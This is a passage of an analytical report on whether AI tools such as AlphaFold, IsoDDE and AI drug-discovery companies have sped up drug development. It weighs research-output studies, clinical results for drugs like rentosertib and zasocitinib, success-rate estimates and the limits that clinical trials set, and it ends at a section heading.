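Isomorphic's answer is a system called IsoDDE. The company reports that it is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar combinations of protein and drug, predicts binding strength better than the best physics simulations, and can find hidden pockets in a protein from its amino-acid sequence alone. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance" but complained that outsiders know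 nothing of the details.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell why IsoDDE is better. Diego del Alamo, of the drug maker Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried to get private structural data from drug companies, but how much that data contributed is not publicly known. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, thinks it was not essential, because his own team is still making large gains with public data. If he is right, better models can still get much more out of existing measurements.

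None of these systems shows which proteins cause a disease. Isomorphic Labs seems to see this as its next problem. When it announced a $5 billion funding round in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), it said it would work with partners on the biology of disease. Its first drugs had not yet entered human trials.

### What happened to research after the release

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have made the most direct test of whether AlphaFold's predictions led towards drugs. They used the fact that the release added little information about proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved, but gave researchers good structures for proteins that hadn't been solved.

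Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, using a database in which expert curators link each protein to the important papers about it. The comparison group was the roughly 8% of proteins in the database that had an experimental structure before July 2021. These solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers as the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth. One of their main estimates is a relative increase of about 22% in papers about unsolved proteins. That would be the result if, for example, papers about unsolved proteins rose by 34% after the AlphaFold release and papers about solved ones rose by 10% (1.34 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ 22%).

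| What Hill and Stein counted | Change for unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones |
|---|---|
| Basic research papers, whole period after release | Up 16 to 25% |
| Basic research papers, 2024 only | Up 35 to 40% |
| Papers on disease, gene expression, sequences and interactions, 2024 only | Up 60 to 100% |
| Early drug tests | No clear change |

The count excludes papers that only reported a structure, so the increase reflects other work on these proteins. For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on the zebrafish egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported the idea.

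There is good evidence that AlphaFold drew scientists to unsolved proteins around 2021, though something else might have. Research on solved and unsolved proteins had been growing at similar rates beforehand, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on solved ones. But the increase is only relative to solved proteins, so part of it could come from scientists moving away from those. The average unsolved protein still gets far less attention than the average solved one.

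Hill and Stein looked for a corresponding change in drug research using ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory tests that check whether a possible drug binds to a protein or affects it. Such tests come years before a human trial, so they should be among the first signs that drug makers are working on a new target. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in tests on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones.

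This result does not prove that AlphaFold had no effect. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise, and drug companies never publish many of their tests. ChEMBL dates tests by publication, so a project that began in 2023 may not appear by 2024. The comparison group is proteins with solved structures, so the study cannot detect any help AlphaFold gave with familiar targets. It tests BioCentury's prediction about new targets but provides little evidence on whether chemists now design drugs faster.

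Hill and Stein do not think that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. Their reason is that a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those. Their preferred explanation, which they call speculative, is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Companies first want to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes years of work in cells and animals. The growth in papers on disease suggests that this work is under way.

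### Effects on scientists' output

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed 5 million papers, patents and protein structures for *AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report. Scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers than comparable researchers, and laboratories that did so published 5.1% more. They submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures, and patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite their work.

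The patent result suggests progress towards medicines, but other recent advances in structural biology had a similar effect, and a patent that cites a paper is still far from a drug. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, yet the scientists who used it saw no increase in clinical citations of their overall work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also cannot rule out that more productive scientists took up AlphaFold sooner, and Hill and Stein cite research on structural biologists' careers that found they did.

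AlphaFold has not replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found that scientists kept depositing structures at about the same rate as before. They also found that many scientists now use a prediction as the starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. Among proteins with no close relative of known structure, more than half of those solved from X-ray data by early 2024 started from an AlphaFold model.

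Researchers disagree about whether experiments now explore less familiar proteins. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Full high-confidence coverage raised the number of experimental structures by 41%, and repeat studies of proteins that already had a structure by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those were mostly similar to familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI models will therefore have plenty of new training data but little variety in it.

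Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share of new structures that came from unfamiliar proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling around AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. This estimate assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued. Papers that didn't cite AlphaFold showed no such change, which makes a coincidence less likely.

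Mohnen and Gans found that scientists now produce more structures showing a protein in a different shape or with another molecule attached, which is much of what AlphaFold 2 leaves out. This may be the most useful finding for drug makers. AlphaFold supplies the basic shape, which seems to have freed experimenters to measure some of the things chemists need.

### Was structure ever the main obstacle?

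Critics take the lack of drug tests as evidence that not knowing protein structures was never what held drug makers back. Defenders answer that five years is too short a time to judge. The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* gives some support to both sides. It suggests that there may not have been enough time and that AlphaFold 2 covers only a narrow part of drug development.

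The defenders are right that the lack of an approved drug from AlphaFold is no evidence against it. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, a drug that entered preclinical work on the day of the July 2021 release would be approved in early 2031. A company starting with an unfamiliar protein would need several more years.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the missing drug tests. A laboratory can begin testing molecules against a new target within months if it already has reason to think the target matters. Basic researchers responded to AlphaFold quickly enough for the effect to be visible by 2024. Critics say drug makers were held back by not knowing which targets matter, rather than by a lack of protein structures. That better explains why basic research responded and drug testing did not, though the data are too noisy to settle the question.

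Defenders can also point to newer systems that cover more of the process, such as AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, which do address real gaps. These systems should help most with targets that researchers already understand, like HIV's protease. They offer less for Alzheimer's, where researchers don't know which protein to target.

Extending Hill and Stein's data to 2030 would help, but a late rise in drug tests would fit both views, because the critics also expect tests to follow once biologists understand the proteins. A better study would separate out the unsolved proteins that already had strong genetic evidence linking them to a disease in July 2021. If the lack of a structure was holding drug makers back, tests on those proteins should have risen soon after the release, relative to tests on solved proteins with equally strong evidence. If tests rose only where biologists had since worked out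 a protein's role in disease, the critics were right that the obstacle was understanding the proteins. Including companies' unpublished tests would make the answer much more reliable, and companies could share yearly totals for each protein without revealing the molecules they tested.

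## How drugs found with AI have fared in human trials

AlphaFold's predictions are too recent to have led to an approved drug, but companies were using other kinds of AI to find drugs before its release. The first molecule that its makers described as designed by AI entered human trials in January 2020, and many others have followed. By December 2026, a few had reached Phase 3, several had failed, and the FDA had not approved any new molecule that AI clearly discovered.

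### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

The term "AI-discovered drug" has no legal meaning. The FDA does not record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so anyone who counts such drugs has to decide which to include and usually has to trust what companies say about themselves. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, describes a wide range of AI use. In some projects AI proposes a new target and designs the molecule. In others it speeds up a single step, such as screening compounds, and chemists do the rest.

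Counts of AI drugs in human trials vary with the definition used. In a 2024 analysis of more than 100 companies built around AI, published in *Drug Discovery Today*, Jayatunga and colleagues found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, these included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use, and drugs for which AI had found the target but not the molecule. Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The trade outlet Medspark put the number at over 173 early in 2026.

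Jayatunga and colleagues found 67 drugs found with AI in trials in late 2023, so the number has grown about two and a half times in little more than two years. Medspark reported only about two dozen for late 2023, which would mean sevenfold growth, but that figure may be the 24 that had finished Phase 1. IntuitionLabs notes that the 67 were about 1% of the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development.

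The looser the definition, the further AI appears to have got:

| What AI or other software did | Most advanced example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung fibrosis | Phase 3 trial registered |
| Designed the molecule for a known target | GB-0895, for severe asthma | In Phase 3 |
| Simulated the molecule's binding, mostly with physics | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Under FDA review |
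| Chose targets separately for each patient | Intismeran autogene, for skin cancer | Phase 3 trial met its goals |
| Suggested a new use for an old drug | Baricitinib, for Covid-19 | Approved in 2022 |

In early 2020, the London company BenevolentAI used its software to look for approved drugs that might help people with Covid-19, and identified the arthritis pill baricitinib. Trials later showed that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for hospital patients. Few people would call baricitinib an AI-discovered drug, since AI found only the new use, but the 75 drugs in the 2024 count include other existing drugs for which AI found a new use.

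Intismeran autogene, a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, is different for every patient. An algorithm examines the mutations in a patient's tumour and picks those the immune system seems most likely to recognise, and Moderna makes a vaccine from them. The companies have announced that patients who received it with Merck's existing drug Keytruda went longer without their cancer returning or spreading. In the Axios article *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) regard this as making decisions for individual patients more than as developing drugs. That seems too strict, because without the algorithm's choices there would be nothing to put in the vaccine. But immunologists came up with the idea of vaccinating people against their own tumours.

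Excluding these two cases, IntuitionLabs reported that no AI-discovered drug had received full FDA approval by the end of July. Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered* reports that none had completed its trials and reached patients.

### Zasocitinib and the question of physics

Zasocitinib is the new molecule closest to approval on many lists of AI drugs. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, which causes thick, scaly patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein that immune cells use to pass on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics, which Abbas Kazimi now runs, discovered zasocitinib. Takeda, a Japanese drug maker, bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

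Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials, one with 693 patients over 52 weeks and the other with 1,108 over 60 weeks. Both compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill (HealthDay, *Zasocitinib Safe, Effective for Moderate to Severe Plaque Psoriasis in Adults*, 2026). Between 52% and 61% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% on the standard severity scale, and about 25% to 33% had completely clear skin. More than nine in ten of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60. AJMC (2026) reports that patients have generally needed injections to get results like these.

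A third trial compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same target. Takeda announced in June that zasocitinib had worked better. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, expected the result to give zasocitinib a commercial advantage. The trial's lead investigator, Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the result to zasocitinib being more selective for TYK2 and blocking the inflammatory signal for longer. The FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

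AI did not find the target, TYK2. Researchers already knew from human genetics that people with a certain variant of the TYK2 gene are less likely to get psoriasis, and Sotyktu, another drug that targets TYK2, went on sale in 2022.

Nimbus designed zasocitinib with software from Schrödinger, which co-founded Nimbus. Schrödinger's best-known method simulates how the atoms of a drug, a protein and the surrounding water move, and calculates whether a small change to the drug would make it bind more tightly to the protein. The method starts from equations for the forces between atoms, whereas newer systems such as Boltz-2 learned from examples of molecules that bind. Schrödinger also uses machine learning to evaluate more molecules than it could simulate, which is one reason zasocitinib appears on lists of AI drugs.

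Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but much weaker evidence about AI. If it is counted as evidence about AI, Schrödinger's failures should be counted too. The company stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase 1 trial died from the treatment.

### Rentosertib: a new target and a small trial

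Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has a much better claim to be an AI discovery. In IPF, scar tissue slowly stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Insilico Medicine used AI to link a protein called TNIK to the scarring, and then to design a molecule that blocks the protein. The company says both steps together took less than 18 months. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the drug's developers, describes their clinical trial as the first to test an AI-designed drug against a target that AI had identified. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, makes the broader claim that rentosertib is the world's first AI-discovered drug, although another drug had entered trials under much the same description in 2020.

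The results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF*. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on the placebo. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung capacity but do not usually reverse it, so a real gain would be remarkable.

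Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, which leaves a lot of room for chance. The published 95% confidence intervals run from a gain of 10.9 mL to one of 185.9 mL for the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL for the placebo. A rough calculation combines the two margins of error:

difference = 98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7 mL

margin of error ≈ √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The true benefit could therefore be nearly 250 mL or nothing. The headline figure also comes from the best of three dosing schedules, and choosing the best result often overstates the benefit. In the drug's favour, lung capacity tended to improve as the dose increased, which is less likely to happen by chance.

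The trial was designed mainly to test safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, and that larger and longer trials must confirm the results. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

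An early result for another IPF drug, ziritaxestat, proved misleading. In a 12-week trial of 23 patients, those who took the drug gained an average of 8 mL of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 87 mL. That 95 mL difference is not far from rentosertib's. But Maher (2023) reports that in two much larger trials, ziritaxestat did not slow the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks. Rentosertib acts on a different protein and may do better, though its early evidence is of the same kind.

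Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial in July 2026, with about 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. The company planned to start the trial at the end of August. If enrolment takes the 16 months that IQVIA found to be average, the last patient will finish treatment around the beginning of 2029.

### Others still in trials

Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, is further ahead with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI. It started the first of two Phase 3 trials in December 2025 and plans to include about 1,600 patients across both. In an earlier Phase 1 trial of 96 people, half of the drug was still in the body after about 89 days. An approved antibody, Tezspire, already acts on the same target, so a drug aimed at that target was already fairly likely to work. AI may have made it possible for patients to inject the drug much less often. This would be useful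 to people with asthma, but it is a much smaller advance than a cure for a previously untreatable disease.

Some earlier-stage trials also look promising. Recursion reported that its drug REC-4881 reduced the number and size of bowel polyps in people with an inherited condition that often leads to cancer. The median reduction was 43% after 13 weeks and 53% by week 25. Iambic Therapeutics reported that tumours shrank in 28% of patients with a certain type of cancer who took its drug IAM1363, including some who had already tried newer treatments. Neither trial had a placebo group, and both companies will need larger trials to show that patients live longer or avoid surgery.

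Isomorphic Labs, the best-funded company in the field, has not announced giving a drug to any patient, so it adds nothing yet to the record in human trials. When it raised $5 billion on 17 November, it said its positive preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reports that this round and an earlier one in May were the two largest in biotech this year. On 18 November the company was still preparing for its first trials and had raised $7.7 billion in total, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

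### The drugs that failed

Recursion's REC-994 was tested as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can be caused by an inherited faulty gene. Recursion's founders switched off such a gene in human cells, photographed the cells, and used software to look for known compounds that made them appear normal again. REC-994 was one of these, which gave the company a treatment to test without anyone having to work out the whole mechanism of the disease.

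In September 2024 Recursion announced the results of a Phase 2 trial in 62 patients. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the drug was safe but that there was little evidence it worked. Brain scans gave some reason for hope, because the malformations had shrunk in 50% of patients on the higher dose and only 28% of those on a placebo. With about 20 people in each group, the difference was four or five patients. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and in May 2025 Recursion dropped the drug, along with two others that had reached trials.

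BenevolentAI's eczema cream, BEN-2293, was similarly disappointing. It blocks the Trk receptors, a family of proteins that the company expected to be involved in both the itching and the inflammation. In a 28-day trial of 91 adults, the cream was safe but reduced neither. The company announced the result in April 2023 and then cut about 180 jobs. The more likely explanation is that blocking these proteins does not relieve eczema, though perhaps too little of the drug reached the right cells.

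AI drugs have failed for other reasons as well:

| Drug and company | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped in 2022 after Phase 1 |
| EXS-21546, Exscientia | Cancer | Stopped in 2023 over doubts about finding a dose that was both safe and effective |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Missed its goal, and a blood marker of nerve damage rose instead of falling |
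| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Stopped in 2025 after two deaths |

DSP-1181 entered trials in January 2020 as the first drug designed by AI. Exscientia and Sumitomo had finished the early research in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. They later dropped the drug with little publicity. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that it had seemed safe, and that companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change of strategy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI designed a poor molecule, people chose a poor target, or neither happened.

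Accounts also differ on why Exscientia stopped developing its cancer drug. The company said it would be hard to find a suitable dose. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of failures in the field, attributes the decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that drugs of this type had little effect. Both explanations may be true, but if the competitor's data was the main reason, a better-designed molecule would not have saved the project.

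Most drugs fail in trials no matter how companies find them, so showing that AI does worse than people requires comparing success rates, not just listing failures.

### The success rates

The best-known figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. By December 2023, 24 of the AI-discovered drugs in the analysis had finished Phase 1, and 21 of them (87.5%) had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. Ten had finished Phase 2, and four of them (40%) had succeeded, about the same as the historical average used for comparison. People still quote these three-year-old figures as if they were current.

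Newer counts cover more drugs but give less information about the results. Haque and Sai-Palm found that 60 of their 117 drugs (51%) had finished Phase 1 and eight (7%) had finished Phase 2. These are completion rates, not success rates, because a drug can finish a trial and still fail it. Jayatunga and colleagues had counted ten drugs that had finished Phase 2 over two years earlier. That total can't fall over time, so the two teams must have drawn up their lists differently.

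The most recent success rates are from the IQVIA Institute. Roland reports that 75% of AI programmes at small companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year period, far above the rate for programmes without AI at similar companies. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few had finished Phase 3 for a useful comparison. Roland doesn't give the number of AI programmes but describes the group as relatively small, because IQVIA checked that each had used AI.

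Nobody has an overall success rate for AI drugs, since so few have got to the end. A rough estimate can borrow the industry's rates for Phase 3 and regulatory review from Chancellor's figures. With the 2024 results for the first two phases, it comes to:

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.177

Nearly 18% of drugs would reach the market, more than two and a half times the industry's 6.7%. IQVIA's findings give a lower estimate:

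| Basis for the estimate | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| AI drugs, 2024 analysis | 87.5% | 40% | 55.0% (borrowed) | 91.8% (borrowed) | 17.7% |
| AI drugs, IQVIA, with the industry's Phase 2 rate | 75% | 28.0% (borrowed) | 55.0% (borrowed) | 91.8% (borrowed) | 10.6% |

Even at the lower estimate, companies would get about 60% more approved drugs from the same number entering trials. That would be valuable, but far less than the improvement Amodei's forecast requires. Both estimates assume that AI drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3, which has yet to be shown.

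### How much the small numbers can bear

Ten drugs are far too few to establish a Phase 2 success rate. With four successes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Using those two values in the calculation gives an overall success rate of 7.5% or 30%, so AI drugs might succeed hardly more often than other drugs or more than four times as often. If their true Phase 2 rate were the industry's 28%, there would still be about a 30% chance of four or more successes in ten. Researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 115 drugs to have a good chance of telling a 40% rate from a 28% rate.

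Whether AI appears to improve Phase 2 success also depends on the benchmark. Jayatunga and colleagues' 40% success rate was in line with their historical average. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared the same result with an industry average of 29%, which made AI look like an improvement in Phase 2 too.

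The Phase 1 result is harder to dismiss as luck. Even if the true success rate were 65%, the top of the usual range, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about once in 75 attempts. These drugs, or the companies that made them, differ in some way from the norm.

One explanation is that AI designs better molecules. Phase 1 success depends largely on the molecule, while Phase 2 success depends more on the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI has become good at making molecules with good drug-like properties but does not yet reduce uncertainty about the biology. This fits the results for REC-994 and BEN-2293, which were both safe but ineffective.

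Another explanation is that the AI companies chose easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Andreas Bender, David Shaywitz and their co-authors that most AI programmes work with familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Old drugs with a new use have an even bigger advantage, since others have usually tested their safety already. These drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and still made up about 15% of it in 2023, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*.

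If the easier projects are the reason, the Phase 2 result is less reassuring than it looks. Drugs with familiar targets should also be more likely to work, because earlier drugs have already shown that acting on those targets helps patients. A group of drugs with more familiar targets than average should therefore do better than average in Phase 2. If it only matches the average, AI may have added nothing there. Checking this requires sorting the drugs by how familiar their targets were, but Roland describes a comparison by company size.

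A high Phase 1 success rate can also reflect what companies do with weak drugs. Large drug makers now often stop them in Phase 1, but a start-up whose value depends on one or two drugs has good reason to continue with anything safe. This raises its Phase 1 rate without its drugs being any better, and should lower its Phase 2 rate. Roland makes this argument and takes the steady Phase 2 rate as a sign that companies using AI are not merely advancing weak drugs. The argument is good, and matching companies by size strengthens it, but with so few programmes, a moderate fall in the Phase 2 rate could easily go unnoticed.

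Companies also drop some drugs without saying why, which can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose 30 drugs enter Phase 1, of which 21 pass, three fail publicly and six disappear from their companies' websites. The success rate is 87.5% if researchers count only the 24 drugs with announced results, but 70% if they count all 30. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that much of the data in the 2024 analysis came from the companies themselves, which are quicker to announce good news, and that they used the term "AI-discovered" for quite different things.

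Even Insilico's researchers wrote in their Nature Medicine paper on rentosertib that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

### Is AI driving drug development?

In September 2026 the Axios writers Primack and Rychlewski argued that AI has become good at finding drug candidates but has done little to show that they will work in the human body. Their main source is *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper by Bender, Shaywitz and their colleagues, which calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, yet very few of the resulting drugs have got beyond Phase 2.

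The best reply to the lack of approvals is that trials take a long time. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in January 2020 would win approval in mid-2030, so the lack of approvals in 2026 is almost no evidence of how good the drugs are. Fortune similarly argued in 2025 that the delays may have little to do with the technology's limits, because regulators deliberately slow drug makers down to protect patients.

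Bender and his co-authors reply that many supporters of AI promised it would make these timelines much shorter, a point Primack and Rychlewski repeat. In rentosertib's case, AI saved time before the trials. But Insilico first gave the drug to volunteers in late 2021, and it took nearly five years, which is about the normal pace, to be ready for Phase 3.

A better reply uses IQVIA's data. If drugs found with AI pass Phase 1 more often and do no worse in Phase 2, more of them will eventually reach patients, even if AI never learns to predict which treatments work. Primack and Rychlewski do not consider this possibility, but it is consistent with their conclusion, because Roland found the improvement only at small companies, not across the industry as a whole.

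The evidence so far supports Axios's view of the present. AI seems to help companies make drugs that are safe enough to test, but nobody has yet shown that it helps them choose drugs that work. An FDA approval for zasocitinib next March would not change that, because people chose its target and much of its design relied on physics-based methods. A clear Phase 3 success for rentosertib would be far more important because AI also proposed its target, though one success would not show how often such drugs succeed.

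The investors who spoke to Axios disagreed about what comes next. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to transform the industry once regulators move faster and there are more data on cells and populations. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will be confined to easy jobs such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA. The hard part is setting up a trial at hundreds of hospitals, negotiating with each one, and finding enough patients.

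## Whether clinical trials set a limit on speed

Even if AI could design a drug in an afternoon, a company would still have to test it in people. Critics of the ten-year promise expect that testing to take years, however fast the laboratory work becomes, and David Ricks of Eli Lilly has said it delays the rest of the process. This is their most concrete objection, because public records show how long trials take.

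### How long human testing takes

*Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured how long it took 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022 to reach approval. It counted from the company's application to begin human trials, usually a few weeks before the first dose. The median was 8.3 years for drugs that went through the ordinary process and 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up treatments for serious conditions. A quarter of the drugs in those programmes took less than 4.8 years.

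Other estimates are higher. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites a total of about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020: 2.3 years for Phase 1, 3.6 for Phase 2, 3.3 for Phase 3 and 1.3 for review. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the company's ten-year figure for 2025 is also a median.

### From twelve years to eight

Suppose a drug takes five years of work before trials, six years in trials and one year in review. If AI cuts the first part to one year, the total falls from 12 years to eight:

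5 + 6 + 1 = 12

1 + 6 + 1 = 8

The early research is now five times as fast, but the whole project is only one and a half times as fast. Even if the early research took no time, the drug would still take seven years.

The example is realistic. Mills reports that OpenAI says a new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, a study of nine companies, found a median of 5.1 years from a company's first financing to Phase 1, and 7.9 years from Phase 1 to approval.

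A drug that takes 12 years to develop would meet the November 2036 deadline in Amodei's investor video only if work on it had begun by late 2024. If saving four years in the laboratory cut the total to eight, a company could start as late as November 2028, so some drugs that nobody has yet thought of could reach patients in time.

But there would be little time to learn from failure. If a company started a drug today and it failed in Phase 2 four years later, a replacement that took another eight years would arrive in 2038. Each disease would get roughly one generation of new drugs, and at the industry's success rate each drug that entered trials would have about a one in 15 chance of approval. Companies could improve the odds by testing many at once. With ten drugs in trials, the chance of at least one approval would be about even:

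1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

That assumes the drugs fail independently. Ten Alzheimer's drugs based on the same mistaken idea would probably all fail.

The critics' argument has a weakness, though, because it leaves out the early research behind a drug. *Timelines of translational science* traced drugs back to the beginning of that research. The median time from there to the first trial was 29 years, compared with eight years from first trial to approval. If AI could cut those 29 years to two, patients would get the treatment in ten years instead of more than 35, without any change to trials. But so far companies have used AI mostly to design molecules, which comes near the end of those 29 years.

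### Amodei's reply: most drugs barely work

Amodei agrees that trials are too slow but thinks they could be faster. In his 2024 essay he blames some of the delay on bureaucracy and much of it on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. He expects AI to produce drugs that work so well that trials could be much smaller and take about a year from start to finish.

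He went further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could process them and that the pipeline "will get jammed up". He wants regulators to drop some requirements designed for "drugs that barely work".

The statistics support him on the size of trials. Researchers describe how well a drug works by its effect size, d:

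d = (average result with the drug − average result without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much patients differ from one another. A common rule of thumb then gives the number of patients needed in each group:

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Those choices give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 16.

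| Effect size | Share of untreated patients that the average treated patient does better than | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 25 |

Because the formula squares the effect size, a trial of a drug that works four times as well needs a sixteenth as many patients. The trial's length falls by less, because each patient's treatment takes just as long. If a trial enrols 25 patients a month and treats each for a year, cutting it from 800 patients to 50 shortens enrolment from 32 months to two and the whole trial from 44 months to 14.

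Smaller trials would also ease the shortage of volunteers. If AI multiplied the number of drugs in trials by ten, and each trial needed a sixteenth of the usual number of patients, companies would need fewer volunteers than they do now.

### Do better drugs get through faster?

The FDA gives a "breakthrough" label to drugs for serious conditions when early evidence in patients suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. If Amodei is right, these drugs should move much faster than others. Wong and colleagues found that the median time between the application to start trials and the application for approval was 5.2 years for breakthrough drugs, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in none of the special programmes.

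Cancer drugs matched to a patient's biology show a larger gain. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that they spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. These drugs often work better because doctors give them only to the patients most likely to respond. Among drugs for rare diseases, however, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a gain of only one year for those with a breakthrough or fast-track label.

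Better drugs get through one to three years sooner in these comparisons, but they still typically take about five years or more. The comparisons are rough because the FDA gives these labels more often in some diseases than in others. Amodei could also say that most breakthrough drugs are only moderately good and that he expects much better ones, but very few drugs have been good enough to test that prediction.

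### Imatinib and the Covid-19 vaccines

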